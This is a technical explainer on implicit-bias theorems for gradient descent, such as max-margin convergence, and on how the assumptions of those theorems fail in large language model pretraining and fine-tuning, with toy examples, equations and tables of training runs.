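# Assumptions of implicit-bias theorems that fail in large language model training

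## What the theorems claim and how language models are trained

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to select one solution among many that fit the data, although no term in the training objective favours that solution. The topic arose because neural networks often have more adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) than training examples. Many settings of the weights then reproduce every training label but give different outputs on other inputs. Vardi (2022) surveys the field in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* and notes that most of these settings do badly on new inputs, yet training tends to find ones that do well. Mathematicians have partly explained this with theorems that identify exactly which solution training selects under certain conditions. Large language model training violates most of those conditions.

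### Several rules for the same data

A small training set has three examples, each with two input numbers and a label: (1, 0) with label +1, (0, −1) with label −1, and (3, 3) with label +1. A linear classifier has one weight per input number, computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and predicts the score's sign as the label. The weights (1, 1) give scores of 1, −1 and 6, and the weights (10, 1) give 10, −1 and 33, so both classify all three examples correctly. But on a new input (1, −2), the weights (1, 1) give −1 and the weights (10, 1) give 8, so they predict opposite labels.

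Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the current weights fit the data. For two labels the usual choice is the logistic loss, which is the sum of log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) over the examples. Here u is an example's score multiplied by its label, so a positive u means a correct prediction. Each term shrinks towards zero as u grows but never reaches it. Scaling up (1, 1) or (10, 1) multiplies every u by the same factor, so the loss falls towards zero in both cases. Either rule can therefore reach any positive loss, however small, and the loss alone does not determine which one training will produce.

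Data like these are separable, meaning that some setting of the model gives every training example its correct label, so training can drive the loss towards zero. The two rules differ in their margin, which is the smallest lead of the correct answer across the training set, measured after fixing the size of the weights. When the weight vector has Euclidean length 1, the direction (1, 1) has a margin of about 0.71 and the direction (10, 1) a margin of about 0.10. No direction has a larger margin than (1, 1), so it is the max-margin solution. Measuring the size of the weights differently can make a different direction the max-margin solution.

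Gradient descent is the basic training algorithm. It computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \eta\,\nabla L(w(t))$$

Here η is the step size, or learning rate, and t counts the steps. Nothing in this rule mentions margins.

### The theorem for logistic regression

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent finds the max-margin direction all the same. They require linearly separable data. The loss must be smooth and decrease towards zero, and its slope must die away exponentially, as the slope of the logistic loss does. The step size stays fixed, below a threshold that depends on the data and on the curvature of the loss, and every step uses the gradient over all the examples. The objective contains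 no penalty on the weights. Then, from any starting point,

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every } n,$$

where each xₙ is an input already multiplied by its label. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every example a score of at least 1, which is another way of writing the max-margin solution. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Since ŵ log t outgrows it, the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ.

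The argument has four steps, and it is worth going through them because each leans on a condition that language-model training puts under strain.

1. No finite setting of the weights minimises the loss. Let w* be any vector that separates the data, and take the dot product of w* with the gradient. The result is a sum over examples of the slope of the loss, which is always negative, times w*·xₙ, which is always positive. Such a sum is never zero, so the gradient is never zero either.

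2. The weights grow without limit. On a smooth loss, gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient to zero. No finite point has a zero gradient, so the length of w must go to infinity, the scores of all the examples with it, and the loss to zero.

3. Only the closest examples keep pulling. In the exponential tail, an example with score w·xₙ enters the gradient with a weight of about exp(−w·xₙ). Suppose the direction of w settles down. As w lengthens along it, an example with a slightly larger score than its neighbour loses influence exponentially fast. What remains are the examples with the smallest score, the support vectors.

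4. Their weighted sum meets the max-margin conditions. From some time on, nearly every movement of w is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. The starting point becomes negligible as w grows, so the limiting direction is such a combination too: ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ, where αₙ is zero for every example whose score exceeds 1. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the max-margin problem. A point that meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum is a KKT point, and in general it need not be the optimum. In this problem it is, because the problem is convex.

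This sketch assumes that the direction of w converges. Most of the full proof is devoted to showing that it does and to bounding the remainder. The growth is logarithmic because the change in w at each step must match the size of the gradient. When w grows like ŵ log t, one step adds about ŵ/t, and a support vector with score log t contributes a gradient of size exp(−log t) = 1/t.

The three-example dataset illustrates all of this. After multiplying by the labels, the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), and ŵ is (1, 1). The example (3, 3) has a score of 6 under ŵ, so its contribution to the gradient decays like t⁻⁶, while the contributions of the other two decay like t⁻¹. At step 1,000, these factors are 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻³. If we leave out (3, 3), replace the logistic loss with its exponential tail, and let the steps become infinitely small (gradient flow), each weight follows wᵢ(t) = log(t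 + exp(wᵢ(0))). Starting from (3, 0), the weights are about (3.40, 2.40) at time 10 and (6.93, 6.91) at time 1,000, so the initial gap between them slowly closes.

Vardi explains that the margin matters because classical learning theory bounds the error of large-margin linear classifiers on new data, so the theorem about the training algorithm also helps explain generalisation. Soudry and colleagues extended their result to more than two classes, and to training one layer of a deep network in a restricted setting. For whole networks, the best-known results cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number a multiplies the output by a fixed power of a. The conclusion for these networks is weaker. According to Vardi, once gradient flow reaches a small enough loss, it converges in direction to a KKT point of a margin-maximisation problem, which may not be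 even a local optimum.

### How a large language model comes about

A large language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Pretraining, the longest and costliest stage, minimises the next-token cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{the tokens before it})$$

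Each position in the text is a classification example with one class per vocabulary entry, about 128,000 in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Cross-entropy is the many-class version of the logistic loss and has the same exponential tail. On this one point practice matches the theorem well, although developers add small extra terms to the loss. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models with public data and code, lists an auxiliary penalty (the "z-loss") with a weight of 10⁻⁵, and the DeepSeek models are trained with a small term that balances the load between parts of the network.

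The runs compared below show the scale of current training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) documents a very recent one. The step counts are tokens divided by batch size. For the two DeepSeek-V4 models, they are lower bounds because those runs began with smaller batches.

| Run | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per step | Steps | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7B | 5.93 trillion | 4.2 million | about 1.4 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
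| *Olmo 3*, 32B | 5.5 trillion | 8.4 million | about 656,000 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash | 32 trillion | up to 75.5 million | at least 424,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | at least 350,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | about 447,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does not fit the usual motivation for implicit-bias theory, which is that models have more parameters than training examples. Its main network has 552 billion parameters and was trained on about 80 tokens for each. Its batches are also large but tiny compared with the corpus, while the theorem assumes full-batch training, in which every step of gradient descent uses the whole dataset. On 45 trillion tokens, one such step would process as much text as the entire training run did.

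Batch size often changes during training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an AdamW run in which the batch rises in stages from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens over 2.07 trillion tokens of training, and the learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports doubling the batch three times, from 262,144 to 2,097,152 tokens, while holding the learning rates fixed, on the reasoning that a bigger batch averages out more of the gradient noise, much as lowering the learning rate would.

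More commonly, the learning rate follows a schedule. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run raises it from zero over 2,000 steps (the warm-up), holds it at the peak until 28 trillion tokens, lowers it along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak by 40 trillion, and keeps it there to the end. Both *Olmo 3* runs also warm up over 2,000 steps, then lower the rate along a cosine curve to roughly a tenth of the peak. Both *Olmo 3* runs also clip the gradient, which means the training code shrinks it to length 1 whenever it is longer.

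Developers rarely pretrain large language models with plain gradient descent. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists prominent language models with their pretraining optimisers, and every disclosed optimiser is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. AdamW divides each coordinate of an averaged gradient by the recent size of that coordinate, so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones, and applies weight decay separately. Muon works on whole weight matrices, replacing the averaged gradient of each matrix with a nearby matrix whose singular values (its stretching factors along different directions) are all about equal. A single model can use several update rules. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Muon for most of its weight matrices, AdamW for normalisation weights and other small parameters, and a third update, which evens out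 the size of rows and columns, for the token embeddings and the prediction head.

The prediction head is the final layer of a language model, and it computes one linear score for each token in the vocabulary. It resembles the classifier in the theorem more than any other part of the model does, although its inputs keep changing while the layers below it learn. Even so, the head is trained with a different optimiser from the one the theorem assumes.

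Weight decay shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. The DeepSeek and Olmo-core runs all set its coefficient to 0.1, so a step with learning rate η multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.1η. This contradicts the second step of the proof, in which the weights grow forever. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each Muon update has a root-mean-square entry of 0.18 before multiplication by η. Decay and update balance when the weights have a root-mean-square entry of 0.18/0.1 = 1.8, so a matrix that starts below that size can never exceed it. However, neither the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run nor the run in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* applies decay to the prediction head.

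The overall size of many weights has little effect on what a language model computes. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which contain normalisation layers. The common type, RMSNorm, divides a vector of activations by its root-mean-square value. Doubling every weight in a matrix that feeds directly into such a layer therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Such weights are called scale-invariant. The models in *Olmo 3* apply RMSNorm to the outputs of their layers and also normalise the attention queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one.

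Most of the text passes through the model about once. *Project Greenhouse* describes exactly one pass over a corpus of 287 billion tokens. The DeepSeek-V4 corpus contains just over 32 trillion tokens, about as many as each training run processed. One epoch can still include repeated documents, however. *Olmo 3* describes a 5.93-trillion-token mix made by copying the best web documents up to seven times and discarding the worst, so a single pass over the mix includes all the copies.

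At the end of pretraining, the loss is still far from zero, at least in the small models for which recent papers report it. The two GPT-2-sized models in *Nothing from Something* (2026) finish 98,000 AdamW steps with training losses of 2.99 and 2.9. In *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026), three models trained with standard Muon end with losses of about 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8 on held-out text. A loss of 2.9 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 5.5 per cent, as a geometric average. Larger models reach lower losses, but some loss would remain for any model because the same context can continue in different ways.

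Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the number of training tokens for two open model families. Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion in fine-tuning. SmolLM3 used 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion in the same stages. Fine-tuning accounts for less than one per cent of the total in both.

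Post-training usually starts with supervised examples of good answers. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), whose figures are typical, a 7-billion-parameter model trains on either 2.9 million examples with written-out reasoning or 2.2 million ordinary instructions, going through the set twice at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. It then trains once on about 260,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, at a rate of 10⁻⁶. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward signal scores them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes through supervised training, reinforcement learning and finally distillation, in which the model generates text and learns to match a teacher model on it. In these last two stages the training text changes with the model, so there is no longer the fixed list of labelled examples that the theorem assumes.

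### The assumptions against the practice

The left column collects what the classical results ask for, from logistic regression and from homogeneous networks together. Not every theorem needs every row.

| Assumption | Language-model practice |
|---|---|
| Separable data | The same context can precede different tokens |
| Training continues towards zero loss | Pretraining losses of about 2.8 to 3.2 in recent small models |
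| Loss with an exponential tail | Cross-entropy has one; small auxiliary terms come on top |
| No penalty on the weights, which grow without limit | Weight decay of 0.1 on most weight matrices |
| Linear model or homogeneous network | Transformers with normalisation layers |
| Tiny or suitably small fixed steps | Warm-up, a peak of about 2 to 6 × 10⁻⁴, then decay to about a tenth |
| Plain gradient descent | AdamW, Muon, or a mixture of update rules |
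| The full dataset at every step | Batches of about 4 to 100 million tokens out of trillions |
| The same examples over and over, without end | About one pass in pretraining, with some documents repeated; one or two passes in fine-tuning |

A theorem may still be useful for language models even if this table lists a mismatch. There are three possibilities for what happens to its conclusion.

A theorem's conclusion may still hold when one of its assumptions fails. An early version of the Soudry proof left out a thin set of "degenerate" datasets, in which some support vector has a coefficient αₙ of exactly zero. The full version covers them and shows that the direction still converges to the max-margin solution, though with a worse bound on the remainder. The restriction therefore came from the proof technique. Vardi notes that many of the gradient-flow results likewise extend to ordinary gradient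 descent and its mini-batch version. But showing that a conclusion still holds takes a new proof or an experiment, even when the broken assumption looks harmless.

When an assumption fails, training may still select a definite solution, but a different one from that in the original theorem. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, also converges to a max-margin solution on separable data when its steps are small enough, but the margin it maximises measures the weights by the sum of their absolute values. The resulting classifier can therefore differ, with more weights at zero. A penalty on the weights can also change the solution. Soudry and colleagues point out that with a penalty of fixed strength, the minimiser is generally not a max-margin solution.

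In the worst case, the conclusion no longer describes anything the run reaches. If we add a fourth example to the toy dataset, the input (1, 0) again but with label −1, no weights can classify both copies of (1, 0) correctly. The conditions that define ŵ then contradict each other, so there is no max-margin solution for the weights to approach, and the total loss can never fall below 2 log 2, about 1.39. The conclusion also fails to describe the run when ŵ exists but training stops long before the weights get close to its direction. Changing the optimiser would change which limit the weights head for, but that helps little in understanding a model that never gets near any of these limits.

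## Check whether the training data can be separated

An image in a labelled dataset normally has one label, but a large text corpus often contains the same context followed by different words. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which can precede "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". A language model computes one probability distribution per context, so when the preceding text is identical, it cannot assign a probability near 1 to "doctor" at one occurrence and to "lawyer" at another. Text with such repeated contexts is not separable, and its loss cannot approach zero.

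### The entropy floor

To find the lowest possible loss, group the training positions by context. Suppose that context j accounts for a share πⱼ of all positions and that token z follows it in a fraction pⱼ(z) of cases, while the model gives that token a probability qⱼ(z). The cross-entropy then splits into two sums:

$$L = \sum_j \pi_j \sum_z p_j(z)\log\frac{1}{p_j(z)} \;+\; \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, q_j)$$

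The first sum does not depend on the model. It is the entropy floor, the lowest loss reachable when the same context precedes different tokens. The second sum averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. The best possible model therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data, whereas a max-margin classifier would select one token for each context and keep raising its probability.

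This formula gives the floor of a particular corpus. The language itself also has a floor, found by replacing the observed fractions with the true probabilities of each continuation. This second floor limits how well any model can predict new text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats this entropy as a property of the text, not the model, and assumes that it falls as a power of the context length. Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of English texts, thought the entropy levelled off at around 100 characters of context. Scheibner (2025) used language models instead in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, and found that for many kinds of text the entropy keeps falling up to at least 10,000 characters.

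Nobody can measure the language floor directly, because any model's loss gives only an upper bound on it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the floor at 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating from the losses of released models on 512-byte contexts. The best model in that comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638. This report gives losses in nats, which use natural logarithms. If a token averages four bytes, 0.593 bits per byte is about 1.6 nats per token.

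### Gradient descent on inseparable data

Gradient descent still behaves predictably on the inseparable version of the toy dataset, in which the input (1, 0) appears with both labels. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) worked out what gradient descent does on any dataset, separable or not.

The first step is to split the data into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive score and gives no other example a negative score, where each score is multiplied by the example's label. The remaining examples conflict, meaning that any weights that get one of them right get another wrong.

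Suppose (1, 0) appears three times with label +1 and once with label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives three copies of (1, 0), one of (−1, 0), and the earlier points (0, 1) and (3, 3). The weights (0, 1) give the last two points positive scores and the other four a score of zero, so (0, 1) and (3, 3) form the separable part. The four copies of (1, 0) have conflicting labels, and they all lie along the first coordinate.

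Gradient descent treats the two parts differently:

- Along the directions that the conflicting examples span, the loss has an ordinary minimum at a finite point, and the weights settle there. In the toy dataset we minimise 3 log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + log(1 + e^(w₁)), which gives w₁ = ln 3, about 1.10. The predicted probability of label +1 for the input (1, 0) is then 3/4, its frequency in the data.
- At right angles to those directions, the conflicting examples exert no pull at all. Only the separable part does, so the weights grow without limit towards its max-margin direction, much as in the proof for separable data. Here that direction is (0, 1).

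The weights therefore approach a ray, v + r·u, where v is the finite optimum, u is the max-margin direction and r keeps growing. In the toy dataset the ray is (ln 3, r). The example (3, 3) also affects the first weight, but its effect fades as r grows.

The finite part converges much faster than the direction. Ji and Telgarsky start from zero weights and shrink the step size as 1/√t, where t is the step number. Up to constants that depend on the data, they bound the squared error by (ln t)²/√t for the finite part and by (ln ln t)/(ln t) for the direction. Both expressions are about 0.19 at a million steps. At a trillion steps, the first has fallen to 0.0008 and the second only to 0.12.

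Training therefore still selects a definite solution, as in the separable theorem, but a different one. The limiting direction alone gives a misleading picture of that solution. The direction (0, 1) gives the input (1, 0) a score of exactly zero, as if both labels were equally likely. The 3:1 evidence is all in the offset, which vanishes in the limit when the weights are divided by their length. When the data have no separable part, the weights converge to the finite optimum, so there is no direction of divergence.

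### Thrampoulidis's two conditions

A language model chooses among many tokens, and most of them never follow a given context. Thrampoulidis extended the analysis to this case for a linear decoder. Each distinct context j has a fixed embedding hⱼ, a vector of d numbers. The decoder has one weight vector w_z per token z, and the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is w_z·hⱼ. Let Sⱼ be the set of tokens that follow context j at least once in the training data. Thrampoulidis calls this set the context's support.

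The loss can approach the entropy floor if the data meet two conditions. The first is compatibility. Some decoder must reproduce the log-odds of all the tokens that do occur:

$$(w_z - w_{z'})\cdot h_j = \log\frac{p_j(z)}{p_j(z')} \qquad \text{for every context } j \text{ and all } z, z' \in S_j$$

The second is NTP-separability (NTP stands for next-token prediction). Some decoder, usually a different one, must separate the tokens that occur from those that never do, while treating all the tokens that occur alike:

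$$(w_z - w_{z'})\cdot h_j = 0, \qquad (w_z - w_v)\cdot h_j \ge 1 \qquad \text{for every } j,\ \text{all } z, z' \in S_j \text{ and all } v \notin S_j$$

Adding any positive multiple of the second decoder to the first leaves the log-odds among the occurring tokens unchanged and lowers the probability of all the others. As the multiple grows, the loss gets arbitrarily close to the floor, but no finite decoder reaches it because softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero.

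Both conditions can fail when two contexts have embeddings on the same line. Suppose context A has embedding h and is followed by two tokens in the ratio 3:1. If context B has embedding 2h, a linear decoder that fits A doubles the log-odds for B and predicts 9:1, so the data are compatible only if the same two tokens follow B in that ratio. If B has embedding −h instead, a third token that never follows either context makes the data inseparable, because any weights that lower its logit relative to the other two after A raise it after B.

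Both conditions always hold when the embeddings are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts (d > m). Language models fall far short of d > m, because their embeddings have thousands of dimensions and a corpus has trillions of positions. Thrampoulidis points out that non-linear networks can work with far smaller embeddings and that the two conditions extend naturally to learned embeddings, but his theorem covers only the linear decoder.

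If both conditions hold and the step size is constant and small enough for the loss to keep falling, full-batch gradient descent makes the part of the decoder that sets the relative scores of occurring tokens converge to a finite matrix W*, which fits their log-odds exactly. The rest of the decoder grows without limit, and its direction converges to that of W^mm, the smallest matrix (in Euclidean norm) that meets the separability condition. W^mm is a max-margin solution with a new margin, which is how far the tokens that occur score above those that never do.

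Comparing decoders of equal length explains this direction. For large R, the loss of W* + R W^mm exceeds the floor by at most a constant times e^(−R). A decoder of the same length that points elsewhere has a higher loss once R is large enough. If it disturbs the balance among tokens that occur, the mismatch grows with R. Otherwise, it must separate some absent token by less than the full margin, say by 1 − δ, so its excess loss shrinks only like e^(−R(1−δ)). Thrampoulidis first proves the result for the best decoder of each given length and then uses a similar comparison for gradient descent.

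If every context has a single continuation, the loss floor is zero, compatibility holds trivially, and the theorem's separability condition reduces to ordinary multiclass separability. If every token follows every context at least once, training doesn't have to push any token's probability toward zero, so the weights don't diverge.

Real corpora lie in between. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, note that a token can be missing after a context because it does not fit there or because the sample is too small. For example, a corpus may contain neither "geologist" nor "and" after the phrase about excellence in a role. The diverging part pushes both towards zero probability, even though "geologist" would fit there.

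### One context and three tokens

The smallest interesting case has one context and three tokens, which follow it 3, 1 and 0 times. The observed fractions are 3/4, 1/4 and 0, so the entropy floor is

$$\tfrac34 \ln\tfrac43 + \tfrac14 \ln 4 \approx 0.562 \text{ nats}$$

If the context's embedding is the single number 1, the decoder's three weights are the logits. The gradient for each logit is the model's probability minus the observed fraction. If the logits start at zero, each probability is 1/3 and the gradient is (−5/12, 1/12, 1/3). The first step raises the first logit, lowers the second, and lowers the third four times as much.

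Two facts determine the rest. The entries of the gradient always add up to zero, so the logits keep a sum of zero. And the log-odds of the first two tokens must approach ln 3, about 1.10. In the long run the logits are therefore close to

$$\left(a + \tfrac12\ln 3,\;\; a - \tfrac12\ln 3,\;\; -2a\right)$$

with a growing for ever. The third token's probability falls roughly like 2/(3t), so a grows like one third of log t. The table follows gradient flow from zero logits, where training time corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

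| Training time | Logits | Probability of the third token | Angle to (1, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | (2.71, 1.61, −4.32) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4° |
| 10⁶ | (5.01, 3.91, −8.92) | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1° |
| 10⁹ | (7.31, 6.21, −13.53) | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7° |

By time 1,000, the gap between the first two logits is already 1.10 and the loss is within 0.001 of its floor. Further training only makes an improbable token less probable. The direction is still turning towards (1, 1, −2) at time one billion.

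That limiting direction gives the first two tokens equal scores, so it loses their 3:1 frequency ratio, the main thing the model had to learn. If we scaled up this direction alone, the predicted probabilities would tend to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the loss would tend to ln 2, about 0.693 nats. That is 0.131 nats above the floor, and more scaling would not close the gap. On separable data, by contrast, scaling up the max-margin direction drives the loss to zero. So a statement such as "gradient descent converges in direction to the max-margin solution" can be true of next-token prediction and still leave out most of what the model predicts.

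### What the theorem implies for learned representations

Real language models learn their embeddings along with the decoder. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) model this by treating every context embedding as a free vector that training can place anywhere, regardless of the network's architecture. They also require an embedding dimension at least as large as the vocabulary. They add a penalty on the size of the weights and embeddings and study the minimum as the penalty shrinks to zero, rather than following gradient descent itself. The two approaches provably reach the same limit in some convex problems, but this problem is not convex, so they use the equivalence as a heuristic.

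The outcome resembles the three-token example on a larger scale. The logits form a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each context. This matrix splits into a finite part, which holds the log-odds of the tokens that occur, and a growing part, whose direction depends only on which tokens follow which contexts, not on how often. The growing part again maximises a margin, but with size measured by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours matrices with few independent rows or columns.

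This leads to what they call subspace collapse: two contexts that precede the same set of tokens end up with embeddings that point the same way, even if the frequencies differ. If the example had a second context that preceded the first two tokens in the ratio 1:3, its embedding would in the limit have the same direction as that of the first context, although the model would still give the two contexts opposite predictions. The finite parts of the two embeddings would still differ, but they would become an ever smaller share of the whole.

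The experiments are small. One trains a four-layer transformer on about 3,050 examples from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a 104-word vocabulary and about 400 distinct contexts. The loss comes within about 10⁻⁴ of the floor of 1.017, and the angles between the learned embeddings match the prediction well. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories shows a similar pattern, though that comparison uses an approximation to the theory that is easier to compute. Zhao and colleagues say that the best current language models do not reach this regime.

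Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied what the directions mean. They take the table that marks which tokens follow which contexts, subtract each column's average, and split the result into its main components with a singular value decomposition. Grouping words by their signs on the first few components gives recognisable categories, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers. They also find interpretable groups in GPT-2's word embeddings. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because they could not compute the table for GPT-2's training text and had to take the components from the learned embeddings. Such groups would appear under many explanations. They also list the assumption of a large embedding dimension as a limitation, since practical models have fewer dimensions than tokens.

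### The objection that almost every context is unique

All of this depends on contexts that recur with different continuations. But during training, a model usually predicts each token from hundreds or thousands of preceding ones, and a passage that long hardly ever occurs twice unless someone copied it. If every context is unique, each has exactly one continuation in the corpus, so the corpus floor is zero and a flexible enough network can separate the data.

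Thrampoulidis called the case where each context has only one continuation "essentially improbable in practical language modeling". Two years later, *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) took that case as its starting point, on the grounds that nearly all long contexts are unique. The disagreement is mostly about context length, and counts from the training data can help resolve it.

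Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed a training corpus of 360 billion tokens. For each position in a sample of held-out text, they searched for the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in the corpus. The median run was six tokens long. They had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out text, so runs inside a corpus with many duplicates would be longer. Even so, a context of a thousand tokens will almost never recur by chance. When developers deliberately repeat a good document, as in *Olmo 3*, they copy the continuation along with the context, so these duplicates don't prevent the data from being separated either.

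Exact conflicts remain near the start of documents, where contexts are short, but they add little to the minimum average loss. Suppose that only the first ten positions in a 1,000-token document have contexts that recur elsewhere. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the entropy at any position is at most ln 128,000, about 11.8 nats, so these ten positions raise the minimum average loss by at most 0.12 nats per token. The true figure would be lower, since even the opening of a document is far from random.

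Formally, then, the objection is largely right. A typical pretraining corpus with long contexts is nearly separable, and the lowest loss achievable on it is far below the roughly 1.6 nats estimated for the language. For nearly all of the data, a sufficiently large network therefore has parameter settings that push the loss towards zero, which is the main precondition of the classical theorems.

It does not make the next token predictable from what a model can learn about language in general. *Infini-gram* reports that, for more than half of the held-out tokens, the matched run had only one continuation in the corpus, and that this continuation was wrong about a quarter of the time. To get below the language floor on its training data, a model has to recognise individual passages and recall how each one continued.

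A variant of the three-token example shows why it matters whether training gets that far. The variant has only two tokens, A and B. The context occurs four times, each time after a different sentence, so no two full contexts are alike. A linear classifier receives a shared feature of size 1 for the common part and a separate feature of size 0.01 for each of the four sentences. Three examples have the label A and one has the label B. The data are now separable because the small features distinguish the examples.

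Gradient descent from zero weights uses the shared feature first. After a training time of 100, the weight on it is close to ln 3, the loss is about 0.562, and the model gives A a well-calibrated probability of about 0.75 after any preceding sentence, seen or unseen. The small features have contributed almost nothing. They grow enough to account for the one B only much later, after which the loss approaches zero and the weights approach the max-margin direction. In the max-margin solution, scaled so that each example has a score of 1, the shared weight is about 0.5. During training it therefore grows like 0.5 log t, and the probability of A after an unseen sentence tends to 1.

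So the loss on these data can in principle approach zero, but it stays near 0.562 for a long stretch of training. The classical theorem correctly describes the end of this process. It does not describe a run that stops on the plateau, which has learned the frequencies, as it would on inseparable data.

The experiments in *Structure Before Collapse* show a comparable sequence in transformers. When image classifiers are trained long after they fit the labels, they show a pattern called neural collapse, in which inputs with the same label end up with the same representation and different labels end up equally far apart. At this limit, a language model's representation of a context would show only which token comes next and nothing about shared meaning. Language models evidently do represent shared meaning, so the paper examines when they begin to do so.

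In the first experiment, each input combines a colour, a shape and a unique identification number. Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, such as "red circle", and there are 800 examples. The labels are treated as equally different, so "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". Yet by the 30th pass over the data, transformers had grouped the inputs by shared colour and shape. In some models this grouping accounted for nearly all the structure in the representations. By the 10,000th pass the grouping had weakened, and the largest models had come closest to representing all the labels as equally far apart. The grouping also rose and then declined in two more artificial languages, one with a fixed sentence template and one with nested phrases, although narrower models kept more of the shared structure in the nested language.

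A much simpler model without attention, which adds up word vectors and scales the sum to length 1, shows the same two phases. Without the scaling step, the model never collapses and keeps the structure based on meaning. So even for fully separable data, the limit can depend on a detail of the architecture.

These experiments run for thousands of passes over tiny datasets, while pretraining uses most text about once. The authors leave open whether fresh data would change the sequence. They also say that the short contexts at the start of documents, which do recur with different continuations, might help models learn shared meaning early. Nobody has separated the two effects in a real corpus.

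When contexts are unique, whether the data can be separated therefore depends on the network's capacity and training time. The network must be large enough to tell the passages apart and store their continuations. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) puts this capacity on the order of the number of parameters divided by the vocabulary size. Training must also continue long enough to use that capacity.

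This suggests checking two numbers for a given run. The first is the corpus floor at the context length used in training, which can be estimated for open datasets with an index like *Infini-gram*. If the floor is well above zero, Thrampoulidis's version of the theorem is the one to consider. The second number, which matters more if the floor is close to zero, is how much lower the model's loss is on text it has already trained on than on comparable new text. If the difference is small, the model has made little use of the uniqueness of its contexts, and a max-margin limit for separable data has little bearing on its predictions. Smaller datasets with one preferred answer per prompt, such as the pairs used in preference training, are much easier to separate in practice.

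## Check how close the run comes to zero loss

Separable data make a loss near zero possible, but a max-margin theorem describes a trained model only if training reaches one. Soudry and colleagues proved that even in logistic regression, where the loss falls like 1/t after t steps, the distance between the direction of the weights and the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t for almost every dataset. The gap between the current margin and the largest possible one also shrinks like 1/log t. They constructed an example showing that these rates are essentially the best possible.

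### How far the direction lags behind the loss

Halving the remaining error in a run's direction requires doubling the natural logarithm of its step count. For a run that has taken a million steps, the logarithm must rise from 13.8 to 27.6, which takes about a trillion steps in total. The longest run in the table of pretraining runs above, the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model, took about 1.4 million steps.

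A small change to the toy dataset shows the lag. Suppose that (1, 0) occurs three times with label +1 and (0, −1) once with label −1. The extra copies do not affect the max-margin direction, which is still (1, 1). With the exponential loss, gradient flow from zero weights gives w₁ = ln(1 + 3t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t), so the difference between the weights approaches ln 3, or about 1.10. This difference shrinks relative to the weights as they grow, but they grow only logarithmically, so their direction approaches (1, 1) slowly.

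| Training time | Total loss | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 10.1° |
| 10³ | 0.0020 | 4.2° |
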